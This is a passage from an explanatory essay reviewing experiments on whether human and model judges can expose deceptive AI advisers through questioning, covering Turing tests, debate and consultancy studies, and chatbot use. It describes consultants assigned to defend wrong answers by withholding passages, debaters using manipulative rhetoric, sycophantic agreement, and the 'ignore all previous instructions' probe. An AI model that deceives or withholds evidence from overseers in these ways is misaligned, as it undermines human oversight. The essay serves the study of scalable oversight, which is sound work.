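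Interviewers who know what to ask get much better results. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), one expert interviewed 33 people and judged every one correctly. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes the experiment. Students played a quiz for cash with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers, and they could look at the answer sheet while the experimenter was out of the room. Four cheated. The expert, who trained police and soldiers in interrogation, then talked to each student for about four minutes. He asked how they had known the answers they got right, how someone might cheat, and what their partner would say when interviewed next. He also said that cheating for the money wouldn't be so bad, but that cheating to sabotage the study would lead to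 an investigation.

All four cheats confessed, and nobody confessed falsely. In a follow-up, five US federal agents interviewed 89 students. Cheating had occurred in 40 of these cases, and the agents got a confession in 34. The agents' individual accuracy in judging whether cheating had occurred ranged from 94.7% to 100%.

These figures are better evidence of skill at getting confessions than of skill at spotting lies. In the first study, someone who called every student honest would have been right 88% of the time. In the second, anyone who watched the interviews and relied only on the confessions would have been right in 83 of the 89 cases, or 93%. The 34 students who watched recordings from the second study scored 93.6%, almost the same as that rule would give. (For the first study, the paper's abstract gives student viewers' accuracy as 79.1%, while Jarrett gives 92.7%.) The cheats also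 had little to lose by confessing. An AI consultant may never admit that its assigned answer is wrong, however skilful the questions.

Even apart from confessions, the choice of questions can greatly affect how accurately people detect deception. *Diagnostic Utility*, by Levine, Blair and Clare, reports six studies in which small differences in questioning moved people's accuracy reliably above or below chance. In the first three, good questions raised accuracy to over 70% for both students and experienced judges. In Levine's *Deception detection and question effects* (2023), 81 South Korean students judged interviews with Americans in English, and their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 65% depending on the type of question.

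With only two possible verdicts, viewers who were right 30% of the time would have been right 70% of the time if they had reversed every verdict. So liars and honest people did answer differently, but viewers interpreted the difference backwards. Perhaps some questions make honest people sound evasive.

The wording of a question also affects what people admit. Minson and colleagues had 101 people play a hiring manager at a firm where junior staff often complained of abuse. The managers earned an extra dollar if a job candidate accepted the job. The candidate, who worked for the researchers, asked about the firm's culture in one of three ways.

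| What the candidate asked | Managers who admitted the complaints |
|---|---|
| What can you tell me about the current culture? | 12% |
| HR hasn't received any major complaints since the lawsuit, right? | 39% |
| How many major complaints has HR received since the lawsuit? | 100% |

Minson and colleagues argue that a question that assumes a problem makes the asker seem knowledgeable and ready to press the point, so lying looks riskier. They found a similar but smaller effect online, where 900 people answered questions about things like taking a sick day while healthy. When the question assumed bad behaviour, 28% of people admitted to it, compared with 19% when the question assumed good behaviour and nobody when the question was general.

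The general questions did not mention the problem, so leaving it out was hardly a lie. Every manager in the face-to-face study had complaints to report, but a judge can't tell how diagnostic "How many complaints?" is without also knowing what managers say when there have been none. A person can say "none", but a sycophantic chatbot might accept the question's assumption and invent a problem.

### Questions people ask to unmask an AI

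Turing tests are a rare case in which many people have made up their own questions for an AI that is meant to mislead them. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a witness and decides whether the witness is a person or a machine. The machine's task is to pass for a person, so it is almost by definition an imitating adviser.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), 500 people each played one five-minute game, either as a human witness or as an interrogator with a single witness. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a version that is harder for the machine, in which the interrogator talks to a person and an AI at the same time and has to say which is which. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as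 the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who used slang. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

| Type of question | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk and personal details | 36% | 61% |
| Opinions, feelings, humour and experiences | 25% | 50% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 13% | 12% |

One game could include several types. In the 2025 study, interrogators also asked witnesses directly whether they were human in 19% of games, and tested whether they knew things like the weather or the game's layout in 13%. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) lists more inventive attempts, such as switching to another language or asking the witness to say "rickroll" backwards.

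Most of the popular questions did not work well. In 2025, interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or told it to ignore all its previous instructions, but few tried either. Language models can easily imitate small talk because they have learned from a vast amount of it. Far fewer people have written down how they would respond to a bizarre remark from a stranger, and an instruction meant for a machine may get a reply that no person would give.

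These accuracy figures don't prove that some questions are better than others. Interrogators chose their own questions, so those who asked odd ones may already have been better judges. In 2024, interrogators who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but Jones and Bergen note that people may make the accusation because they have already worked out that the witness is an AI. They suggest telling interrogators which questions to use, which would settle whether the questions themselves make a difference.

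A judge in a Turing test also has some idea of what a human witness would say, because everybody knows a good deal about how people talk. An overseer usually lacks that advantage. A judge who has never read the story about Varga, for example, has much less to compare a consultant's answers with.

Questions that expose an imitator can also stop working. A computer might reveal itself by being too good at arithmetic, but in the 2024 study GPT-4 was instructed not to know too much, especially about maths and languages. Interrogators in that study who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. In 2025, with newer models and a different form of the test, such questions were among the least effective.

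## Experiments in which judges question debaters and consultants

Judges in debates and consultancies have to decide whether a particular answer is true, unlike interrogators in a Turing test, so their sessions are the most direct evidence on how well overseers ask questions. But most of these experiments were designed to test whether a second expert helps, and did not vary whether the judge could ask questions. Khan and colleagues did vary this, and found that judges were right equally often whether they could question the debaters or only read a transcript.

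### Judges who could ask as much as they liked

Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions about stories the judges had not read. People played the experts in 250 sessions and GPT-4 played them in the other 163. Judges could ask questions in every round and decided when to stop. A consultant had twice as much space per round as a debater, so the judge could see the same amount of argument in both procedures.

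| Experts | Procedure | Sessions | Judge correct | 95% confidence interval | Average rounds | Bits per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 78% to 89% | 2.7 | 0.09 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 64% to 82% | 4.0 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 68% to 86% | 3.8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 70% to 88% | 4.2 | 0.01 |

The confidence intervals are calculated from the percentages and the number of sessions. This calculation assumes that the sessions are independent, which is only roughly true because the same people judged many of them.

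With human experts, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, with an interval from roughly zero to 21. Judges could ask questions in both procedures, so the gap measures the value of an opponent and doesn't directly measure the value of asking. But judges questioned consultants for longer and still made more mistakes, which suggests that asking was a poor substitute for an opponent.

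The figure of 0.01 bits per round measures how much the logarithm of the judge's probability for the correct answer actually rose, divided by the number of rounds. It is not the expected information gain of the judges' questions. Confident mistakes lower it sharply, so it can be small even when accuracy is 74%. Suppose a judge starts at 50% and ends up favouring the right answer 74% of the time. A judge who always reports 74% confidence gains an average of 0.17 bits over a whole session, while one who always reports 95% loses an average of 0.18 bits.

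The judges tended to be too confident. In human debates, they were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure. In human consultancies, their average score after the penalty for extra rounds was −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by stopping at the start and reporting 50% confidence.

Some judges were much better than others. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, though luck and careful reading may explain part of that. Judges differed most when they questioned a GPT-4 consultant. They had learned that GPT-4 often revealed it was defending a wrong answer if they asked it to summarise the whole story or discuss the other answer. They reached the right verdict 87% of the time when GPT-4 was defending a wrong answer, compared with 60% when a person was. These questions worked on a 2023 model that was bad at deliberate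 lying, and they may be useless against a current one.

### What went wrong when judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues read every session with human experts in which the judge was wrong, about 25 consultancies and 24 debates. They labelled the causes of each error, often more than one per session.

In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater didn't use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few sessions. The 52%, for example, is 13 of 25 consultancies, which gives an interval from about 34% to 70%.

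The figure for stopping after one round is also hard to interpret without knowing how many judges who stopped that early were right. But one transcript shows how stopping early can go wrong. The judge had to decide whether a narrator who had killed a man felt emotional about it or had become completely logical. The honest debater quoted a line about a tear running down the narrator's cheek, and the other debater quoted the narrator calling himself a being of logic. The judge moved to 70% for "completely logical" and ended the debate before anyone had asked the second debater to explain the tear.

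Careful questioning did work in one consultancy, though the paper presents this case as unusual. The question was what the main benefit is of becoming a "changeling", which in the story is a person whose body doctors have altered so that they can live on other planets. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer, superhuman powers, rather than the right one, efficient labour and shorter prison sentences.

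The consultant began with a verified fragment saying that the "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". The judge asked for the rest of the passage and got only the words that came before it. In the next few rounds, the judge asked which powers changelings had, who was speaking in one of the quotes and whether anyone except prisoners went to these planets. The replies shifted the judge's opinion back and forth, and after five of them the judge was 75% confident in the wrong answer.

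Asking for particular stretches of text finally worked. Each verified quote showed its position in the story, so the judge could see where the gaps were and asked the consultant to fill four of them, starting right after the first fragment. The consultant quoted the words on either side of one short phrase but left the phrase out. The judge noticed and demanded the whole passage. The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge's confidence in superhuman powers fell from 65% to 40% after the incomplete reply, then to 10% after the missing words were revealed.

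The consultant gave nine replies, and the judge's final score was about −0.6 after penalties. If the judge had stopped when 75% confident in the wrong answer, the score would have been about −2.2. The questions that asked for an explanation let the consultant choose what to say. The request for numbered gaps gave it much less choice, because the judge could see whether it had complied.

The long consultancy about Pashkov, the spy who sold arms to the Cubans, went badly even though the judge kept asking questions over eleven replies. The right answer was that Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat. Early on, the consultant quoted a line in which Pashkov pockets an invoice from the Cubans' table. When the judge asked what someone defending the other answer would quote, the consultant mentioned that two Cuban agents were later arrested. The judge mostly asked for more evidence of Pashkov's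 intentions and never asked what had happened to the invoice.

In a debate on the same question, the honest debater quoted the passage in which Pashkov leaves that invoice in a stolen car, and the judge was 99% sure of the right answer after three rounds. The passage is near the middle of the story, so the consultancy judge's request for the first and last 500 characters could not have revealed it. That judge ended 60% sure of the wrong answer.

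A good question can also mislead a judge. In another debate, the judge had to decide whether an alien officer trusted a character called Evelyn or was manipulating her. The debaters disagreed about whether Evelyn had shot a man, so the judge asked who killed him. Evelyn had, and the debater with the right answer had lied about it. The judge treated the disagreement as a test of which debater was honest and gave 99% to the wrong answer. Such a test only works if debaters with the wrong answer are more likely to lie about details.

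### Taking the judge's questions away

Earlier debates had given the judge no turn. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one and two turns on questions from QuALITY, and neither kind significantly improved people's accuracy. Michael and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the judges could not interact with the debaters. Parrish's experiments also differed from theirs in two other ways: judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, so they depended less on the debaters, and debaters never had to defend their arguments through more than one refutation.

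Khan and colleagues' results make it less likely that the lack of questions was to blame. Their judges read finished debates without asking any questions and were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

Their main test had 21 judges, 47 questions and 953 judgements. GPT-4-Turbo played all the experts. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the system used the one that a copy of the model rated most persuasive. Each judge worked under all four procedures, on different questions.

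| Procedure | Who questioned the experts | Who gave the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | Human judge |
| Interactive debate | Human judge | Human judge |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | Human judge |
| Interactive consultancy | Human judge | Human judge |

Both consultancies included questions, but only one of the two debate procedures did. Comparing the consultancies can show whether people or GPT-4-Turbo asked more useful questions, or whether it helps judges to ask their own, but not whether questions help a consultant's judge at all.

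Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debate, which surprised Khan and colleagues because interaction lets judges steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about. In consultancy, judges were 78% accurate overall. They were significantly more accurate in debate, in both the static comparison (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). The weaker interactive result might mean that consultancy judges did slightly better with their own questions than with GPT-4-Turbo's, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions of consultancy.

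"Identical" is less precise than it sounds. Each procedure had roughly a quarter of the 953 judgements, or about 238. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two kinds of debate is therefore about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 238) ≈ 0.058

If we again treat every judgement as independent, the results are consistent with questions changing accuracy by anything from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 6. If questions had raised accuracy from 88% to 93%, removing two-fifths of the mistakes, an experiment of this size would have had only about an even chance of detecting the improvement. For the two kinds of consultancy, the margin is about 7 points either way.

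In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge could not extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In another 14%, the judge went along with the consultant despite having no plausible evidence. These figures combine the two versions of consultancy, so they don't show whether people or GPT-4-Turbo failed more often.

GPT-4-Turbo's instructions may have contributed. They suggested that it ask about the parts that seemed most suspicious, probe flawed reasoning and point out unverified quotes. All three concern what the consultant had already said, but the evidence these judges needed was in passages the consultant had avoided. The consultant's instructions told it to answer questions in whatever way best supported its argument, and reminded it that its main objective was to win, "not absolute honesty".

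### When a language model is the judge

Khan and colleagues also used language models as judges on a larger set of 400 questions. GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters, and several models then judged the same transcripts. Every model was less accurate when the debate included GPT-4-Turbo's questions than when it didn't.

In consultancy, further rounds of questions helped. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge rose as the number of rounds increased, up to a maximum of six. Consultants became less persuasive over time whether their answer was right or wrong, so the judge may partly have become more sceptical in general. But general scepticism can't raise accuracy by itself. When half of the consultants are right,

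accuracy = ½ × [P(believed | right) + 1 − P(believed | wrong)]

Accuracy could rise only if questions made the judge lose more trust in consultants who were wrong than in those who were right, because an equal loss of trust in both would leave accuracy the same.

A 2024 study of model judges by Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared debate with having the judge answer the question without hearing from any expert. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not consistently beat this direct approach when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on. Debates about stories may therefore succeed partly because the judge has no other way to learn the facts.

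These results come from models that are now very old, but results with newer judges are also mixed. When Carro and colleagues had models read debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Neither result measures how well the judges ask questions, because the debates were already complete when they read them.

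### Why the questions may have made no difference

The judges in static debates may already have been so accurate that asking questions could add little. Khan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 89% for people who read the whole story without a time limit, though they expect accuracy on the questions they selected to be higher. GPT-4-Turbo, given the full text, answered 92.5% of questions correctly. If that were also the limit for people, perfect questioning could have raised the judges' accuracy by only 4.5 points, which is less than the experiment's margin of error.

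But the limit on accuracy was probably higher. When the researchers pooled several judges' verdicts on the same question, weighting them by confidence, accuracy in debates rose to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had seen a separately generated debate, so some may have seen better arguments than others. Even so, most of the questions that individual judges got wrong were evidently answerable from debates of this kind. An improvement was therefore still possible, although high accuracy made it harder to detect.

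The judges may also have had too few turns. A three-round debate gave them two chances to speak, and they could not follow up on anything in the last round. In a survey during the earlier trials, 44% of the judges who replied said that more than three rounds would be useful. But the judges of human debates in Michael and colleagues' experiment could continue for as long as they liked, and they stopped after 2.7 rounds on average. Some of them stopped too soon, so further questions might still have helped. The tests with longer debates and model judges don't show whether they would have, because those tests added rounds of argument rather than questions.

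A third possibility is that the debaters offered poor evidence. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotes badly, often overlooking one that would have settled the debate. This is clearly a major cause of mistakes, but it doesn't explain why questions failed to help, because a debater who overlooked a decisive passage might have found it if the judge had asked about the right event.

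Either the judges didn't ask for the missing passages, or they asked and the debaters didn't provide them. The error analysis slightly favours the first explanation, because the honest debater failed to address the judge's questions in only 5% of the mistaken debates, or about three of 57. Roughly half of the 57 were static debates, in which judges couldn't ask questions, so the proportion among interactive debates was probably nearer one in ten. In most of the mistaken interactive debates, the honest debater seems to have addressed the judge's questions, but the judge still didn't get the evidence.

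This doesn't prove that the judges asked bad questions. They hadn't read the story, so even an excellent question might have missed the key passage. A debater can also address a question without choosing the best quote. To tell which happened, researchers would have to score the questions and replies separately, which the error analysis didn't do.

Questions may also have weakened debaters' arguments. Each debater had at most 150 words per round, so answering the judge left less room for everything else. If some questions drew out useful evidence and others wasted space, the two effects could cancel out. This would fit the drop in model judges' accuracy, but nobody measured these effects in the human sessions.

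The opponent may have already done much of the judge's questioning by challenging weak claims and producing quotes the other side left out. If so, questions should matter more in consultancy, where further rounds did help model judges. The human experiment can't test this because it didn't include consultancy without questions.

Pooling several judges' verdicts raised accuracy by at least 7 points in a set of debates where letting judges ask questions had no measurable effect. Overseers with a fixed amount of human time might therefore gain more from having several people read a debate than from letting one person ask questions. However, pooling requires several complete judgements for every question.

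### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues studied judges who already had opinions about the topic, which is rare when the questions are about a fictional story. The debates covered real topics such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They collected 507 human judgements across five experiments and chose the judges so that about half began with the wrong general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side.

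Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. So judges did better after a debate they could not influence than after consultancy, which the researchers describe as including questions from the judge, much as in the experiments about stories.

The evidence for that comparison is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. The percentages are consistent with samples of 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. With samples of that size, the interval for accuracy after a debate runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with an interval from −6 to 24. The debate judges improved significantly on their starting accuracy, but they started 10 points lower than the consultancy judges,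 so they had more mistakes to correct.

The overall accuracy for consultancy also can't show what went wrong in the questioning. A judge who believed that supersonic airliners never flew might have asked only about test flights and cancelled projects, or might have asked directly about passenger services and got a misleading reply.

### Rhetoric that a judge cannot interrupt

Liu and colleagues tested whether the way a debater argues can sway a judge when the facts stay the same. Each of 369 people read one six-turn debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side tried to exploit a known bias by leaning on information that the judge saw first, making the argument longer, including logical fallacies or using jargon. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

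On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, compared with a debate in which neither side did (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching a technique from one side to the other would therefore change a suspect's share of the verdicts by about 17 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

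The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and moved none the other way. The 8.6-point figure therefore applies to rhetoric that had already worked on a model, not to debates in general. This is still a realistic test for oversight, because training debaters to win also selects the arguments that work on judges.

These judges could not ask anything, so the study doesn't show whether questions would have protected them. A judge puzzled by a technical term could ask what it means, and a plain explanation might make it much less persuasive. Fallacies are harder to deal with, because a judge who accepts the faulty step has no reason to ask about it. An anchor could even influence the questions, if the judge spends both turns asking about the suspect the first speaker brought up.

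## Open conversation with an AI that is usually right

A judge who believed every consultant in the previous experiments would have been right about half of the time, because the researchers assigned the wrong answer in about half of the sessions. An ordinary assistant chooses its own answer, which is usually correct on many subjects. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything it says without asking any questions is also right 90% of the time, but accepts every mistake the assistant makes.

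Researchers call this arrangement open consultancy. They don't yet know whether people who talk to the assistant do any better than people who simply defer to it.

### Why deferring is hard to beat

Suppose there are two possible answers, so a judge who rejects the assistant's answer picks the other one. If the assistant is right with probability a, and the judge rejects wrong answers with probability c and right answers with probability f, then

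accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

A judge who always defers has an accuracy of a, so questioning improves accuracy only if

c / f > a / (1 − a)

When an assistant is right 90% of the time, a judge has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one for most rejections to be correct. The table shows the results for a judge who rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

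| Assistant is right | Accuracy if the judge defers | Accuracy if the judge questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 82.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |
| 99% | 99% | 89.7% |

The judge is equally skilled in every row. Out of 1,000 answers from the assistant that is right 90% of the time, the judge catches 60 of the 100 mistakes but rejects 90 correct answers. Questioning this assistant therefore lowers accuracy, but the judge should still do it if approving a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

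The same threshold applies to single replies. If an assistant that is right 90% of the time has chosen answer A in the Varga case, the judge should still lean slightly towards A even after an honest "no" to the timing question.

### Chatting with an unreliable model in 2022

An early experiment made questioning look very promising. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer four-option multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. They used sandwiching, an approach proposed by Ajeya Cotra in which the model is more capable than the participants at a task but less capable than experts, who can check the results afterwards.

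One group answered exam questions from MMLU, which range from high school to professional level. Another answered QuALITY questions. Unlike the judges in the debate experiments, this group could see the story but had only five minutes, not enough time to read it. The results for each task come from four people, who each answered 100 questions with the model and 100 without.

| | Exam questions | Stories |
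|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People chatting with the model | 75% | 77% |

Participants said several strategies helped them. On exam questions, they asked for facts and definitions before asking for help with the whole question, so that a false answer wouldn't influence them too early. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation after each one. On stories, they asked for a quote that contained the answer and then searched the text for that quote.

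Resetting was useful because the model tended to stick to whatever it had already said. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and, when asked again after a reset, repeats a right answer 95% of the time but a wrong answer only 60% of the time. The probability that its first answer was right falls from 75% to 27% if the answer changes, and rises to 83% if it stays the same. But if the model also repeats wrong answers 95% of the time, the judge learns nothing from asking again.

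In rough outline, one published conversation led a participant to the wrong answer about which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant asked whether it was the laissez-faire style and then, after a reset, whether it was the authoritarian style. The model answered "false" both times, so the participant chose democratic leadership, but the right answer was authoritarian. The model's two explanations differed slightly on which style had produced the most work, but both counted against the right answer.

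Chatting also raised people's average confidence on exam questions from 54% to 80%. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

The experiment has some limits. Participants learned the right answer after each question, which overseers usually can't do. The researchers also left out one person from each task who had done far better than the others without the model (84% on exam questions and 89% on stories). Most important, no group saw the model's answers without being able to ask follow-up questions, so the results show that access to the model helped but not whether questioning it did.

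### Answering when you know and deferring when you don't

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found that people who answered exam questions correctly had written 4.52 messages on average, compared with 5.60 for people who answered incorrectly. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer. For someone with a 75% chance of being right, that means a 74% chance with one more message and a 68% chance with five more. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right.

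*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, gives figures for a replication with a stronger model. The pattern was more pronounced there, with an average of 3.61 messages for right answers and 5.80 for wrong ones (odds ratio 0.85). On stories, the number of messages had no significant relation to accuracy in either dataset, and the averages in the original were 4.53 and 4.54.

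Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have followed a simple strategy on the exam questions, answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. Someone who does this can score higher than the model, and higher than they would unaided, without ever spotting a mistake in the model's reasoning.

A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole gain. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess among the four options on the rest. They will score about 57% alone, as the participants did. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right 57% of the time on those questions, they will score

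0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%

People got this score when they chatted with the model. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people can always tell when they know the answer, and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the rest. Still, it shows that a gain of this size requires no skill at questioning.

The strategy also helps less as models improve. If a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right with probability m, the gain over always deferring is k × (1 − m). With k at 43%, that is 18 percentage points for a model that is right 57% of the time and 2 points for one that is right 95% of the time. There is no gain if the model's mistakes are all on questions the person can't answer.

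The gain on stories needs a different explanation, because people had no time to read the story and few would have known the answer in advance. A plausible one is that they asked for quotes and then found them in the text. This gain is probably the best sign in the experiment that questions helped, and it came on the task where people could check the replies themselves.

### Do extra questions do any harm?

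People probably ask the AI more when a question is hard, so the link between longer conversations and wrong answers doesn't mean that asking more makes people less accurate. Suppose that on easy questions people write three messages and are right 90% of the time, up from 85% if they had asked nothing. On hard questions they write seven messages and are right 60% of the time, up from 45%. Longer conversations would then go with more wrong answers, even though asking helped in both cases.

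Some of the data fit this explanation. Accuracy was highest when people wrote no messages, presumably because they already knew the answer. Similarly, a reset may be a sign that someone had become suspicious rather than a cause of mistakes.

Since the same four people answered all the exam questions, researchers could compare longer and shorter conversations about the same question. This would control for some of the differences in difficulty, but a question may still be easier for someone who knows the subject. A better test would randomly assign people to ask few or many questions. The deference explanation doesn't depend on the result, because it only requires that people asked little when they knew the subject and relied on the model when they didn't.

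### Questions that people could not answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues next ran an experiment where the simple strategy would be of little use. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and people's first guesses were right only 55% of the time. People could then chat with GPT-3.5 but could not look anything up. The instructions included strategies recommended by Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as resetting the conversation to cross-examine the model. Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each option.

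| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model, asked directly | 75% |
| People who chatted with the model | 69% |
| People who read both arguments, then chatted | 73% |

People who only chatted did significantly worse than the model alone (p = 0.003). For those who also read the arguments, the difference from the model could be due to chance.

The participants had some ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers had chosen each person's four questions so that the model's direct answer was wrong on exactly one, which makes 192 wrong answers in all. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases (38%). Given their overall accuracy of 71%, they must also have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. To do better than accepting every answer from a model that is right 75%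 of the time, they needed to be more than three times as likely.

Only some of the 72 successes were due to good questions. In 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the researchers the wrong one earlier. Another 12 had other explanations, such as people apparently choosing the opposite of the answer they intended, or getting no useful information. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. The researchers did not do the same analysis for the model's right answers, so it isn't clear how often a contradiction led someone to reject a right answer.

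Reading both arguments seems to have made people more accurate when the model was wrong, although this finding comes from an exploratory analysis. People who read both also moved less towards the model's answer overall. These results fit the earlier evidence that people write more diagnostic questions when someone names a rival hypothesis, but the arguments may also have helped directly, without improving anyone's questions.

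The researchers also tested whether a good questioner's approach would work on new questions. They showed GPT-3.5 a conversation from each participant and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 other questions. The most successful imitation raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. It imitated a participant who had unusually long conversations with the model, and Recchia and colleagues think the extra steps mainly gave the model a chance to correct itself. Because this was the best result from 192 participants, luck may also explain part of the gain.

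They doubt that looking for contradictions will work on a model that deceives competently or makes the same mistake every time. A current model would probably contradict itself less often than GPT-3.5 did. It was also hard to do better than deferring to the model in their larger experiment, where some people received suggested questions.

### When the user has facts that the AI needs

In these experiments, people could paste the whole question into the chat, but someone asking about their own health has to decide which facts to mention. If they leave out important facts, an AI that is usually right may give a wrong answer.

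Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain each scenario and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others could use whatever they normally would, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

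When the chatbots received the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time on average. In conversations with participants, they did so 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Fewer than 35% of these participants' final answers included a relevant condition. People without a chatbot named a relevant condition more often, and were about equally good at choosing what to do.

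Information went missing in both directions. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out details the chatbot needed. In seven of those 16, users gave more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Several people mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" This is a positive test, and it also encourages the chatbot to talk about stress instead of asking about other symptoms.

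People then had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant tested the chatbot by holding back some information and later using it to check the suggested conditions. This can work if the withheld fact is much more likely with one condition than with another.

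The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people found difficult. Experiments with model judges may therefore be a poor guide to how well people question an AI.

The chatbots in this trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. But people may ask an AI fewer questions when it asks them more. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people read responses from a language model, some of which contained planted errors. People wrote follow-up requests in 54% of trials when the model had asked no clarifying questions, and in 40% when it had. They also named the error slightly less often after clarifying questions (30% against 38%), though that difference could be chance.

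### What people ask chatbots in everyday use

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how users responded to chatbots in 98,007 real conversations. When an answer contained a claim or recommendation the user could check, 28.7% of replies either checked it, for example by asking for a source, or challenged it. In the rest, the user carried on without visible doubt.

Some conversations contained far more doubt than others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users checked or challenged the AI in more than 70% of those replies. Conversations this sceptical were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing.

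These figures measure how often people express doubt, but not whether they ask good questions. Biswas and Lin count "Are you sure?" as checking, although it helps detect errors only if the chatbot is more likely to change its answer when it is wrong than when it is right. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study found that the model accepted valid corrections but also agreed with users' misunderstandings. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) more usefully distinguishes students who ask an AI to recheck its work from students who ask follow-up questions designed to expose errors.

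People may also notice a mistake without mentioning it. In *Is That Clear?*, people who had received no clarifying questions later said they had noticed the planted error in 50% of cases, but had named it in a request in only 38%. Some of the people whose replies Biswas and Lin classed as accepting an answer could also have had doubts they didn't mention.

Others check the answer elsewhere. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), the most common ways of checking a chatbot's claims included searching online and reading the sources it gave. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that 52.8% of the researchers it surveyed checked AI-written code by running it, while only 2.8% asked the AI to explain the code or answer follow-up questions. Running a program is often a better test than asking about it, so the low figure doesn't mean these researchers would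 be bad at questioning an AI, but they get little practice at questioning one for cases where they have nothing to run.

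## Questions asked by the opposing debater

People who rarely challenge a chatbot might not need to if another AI challenged it for them. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the human judge only reads the debate and picks a winner.

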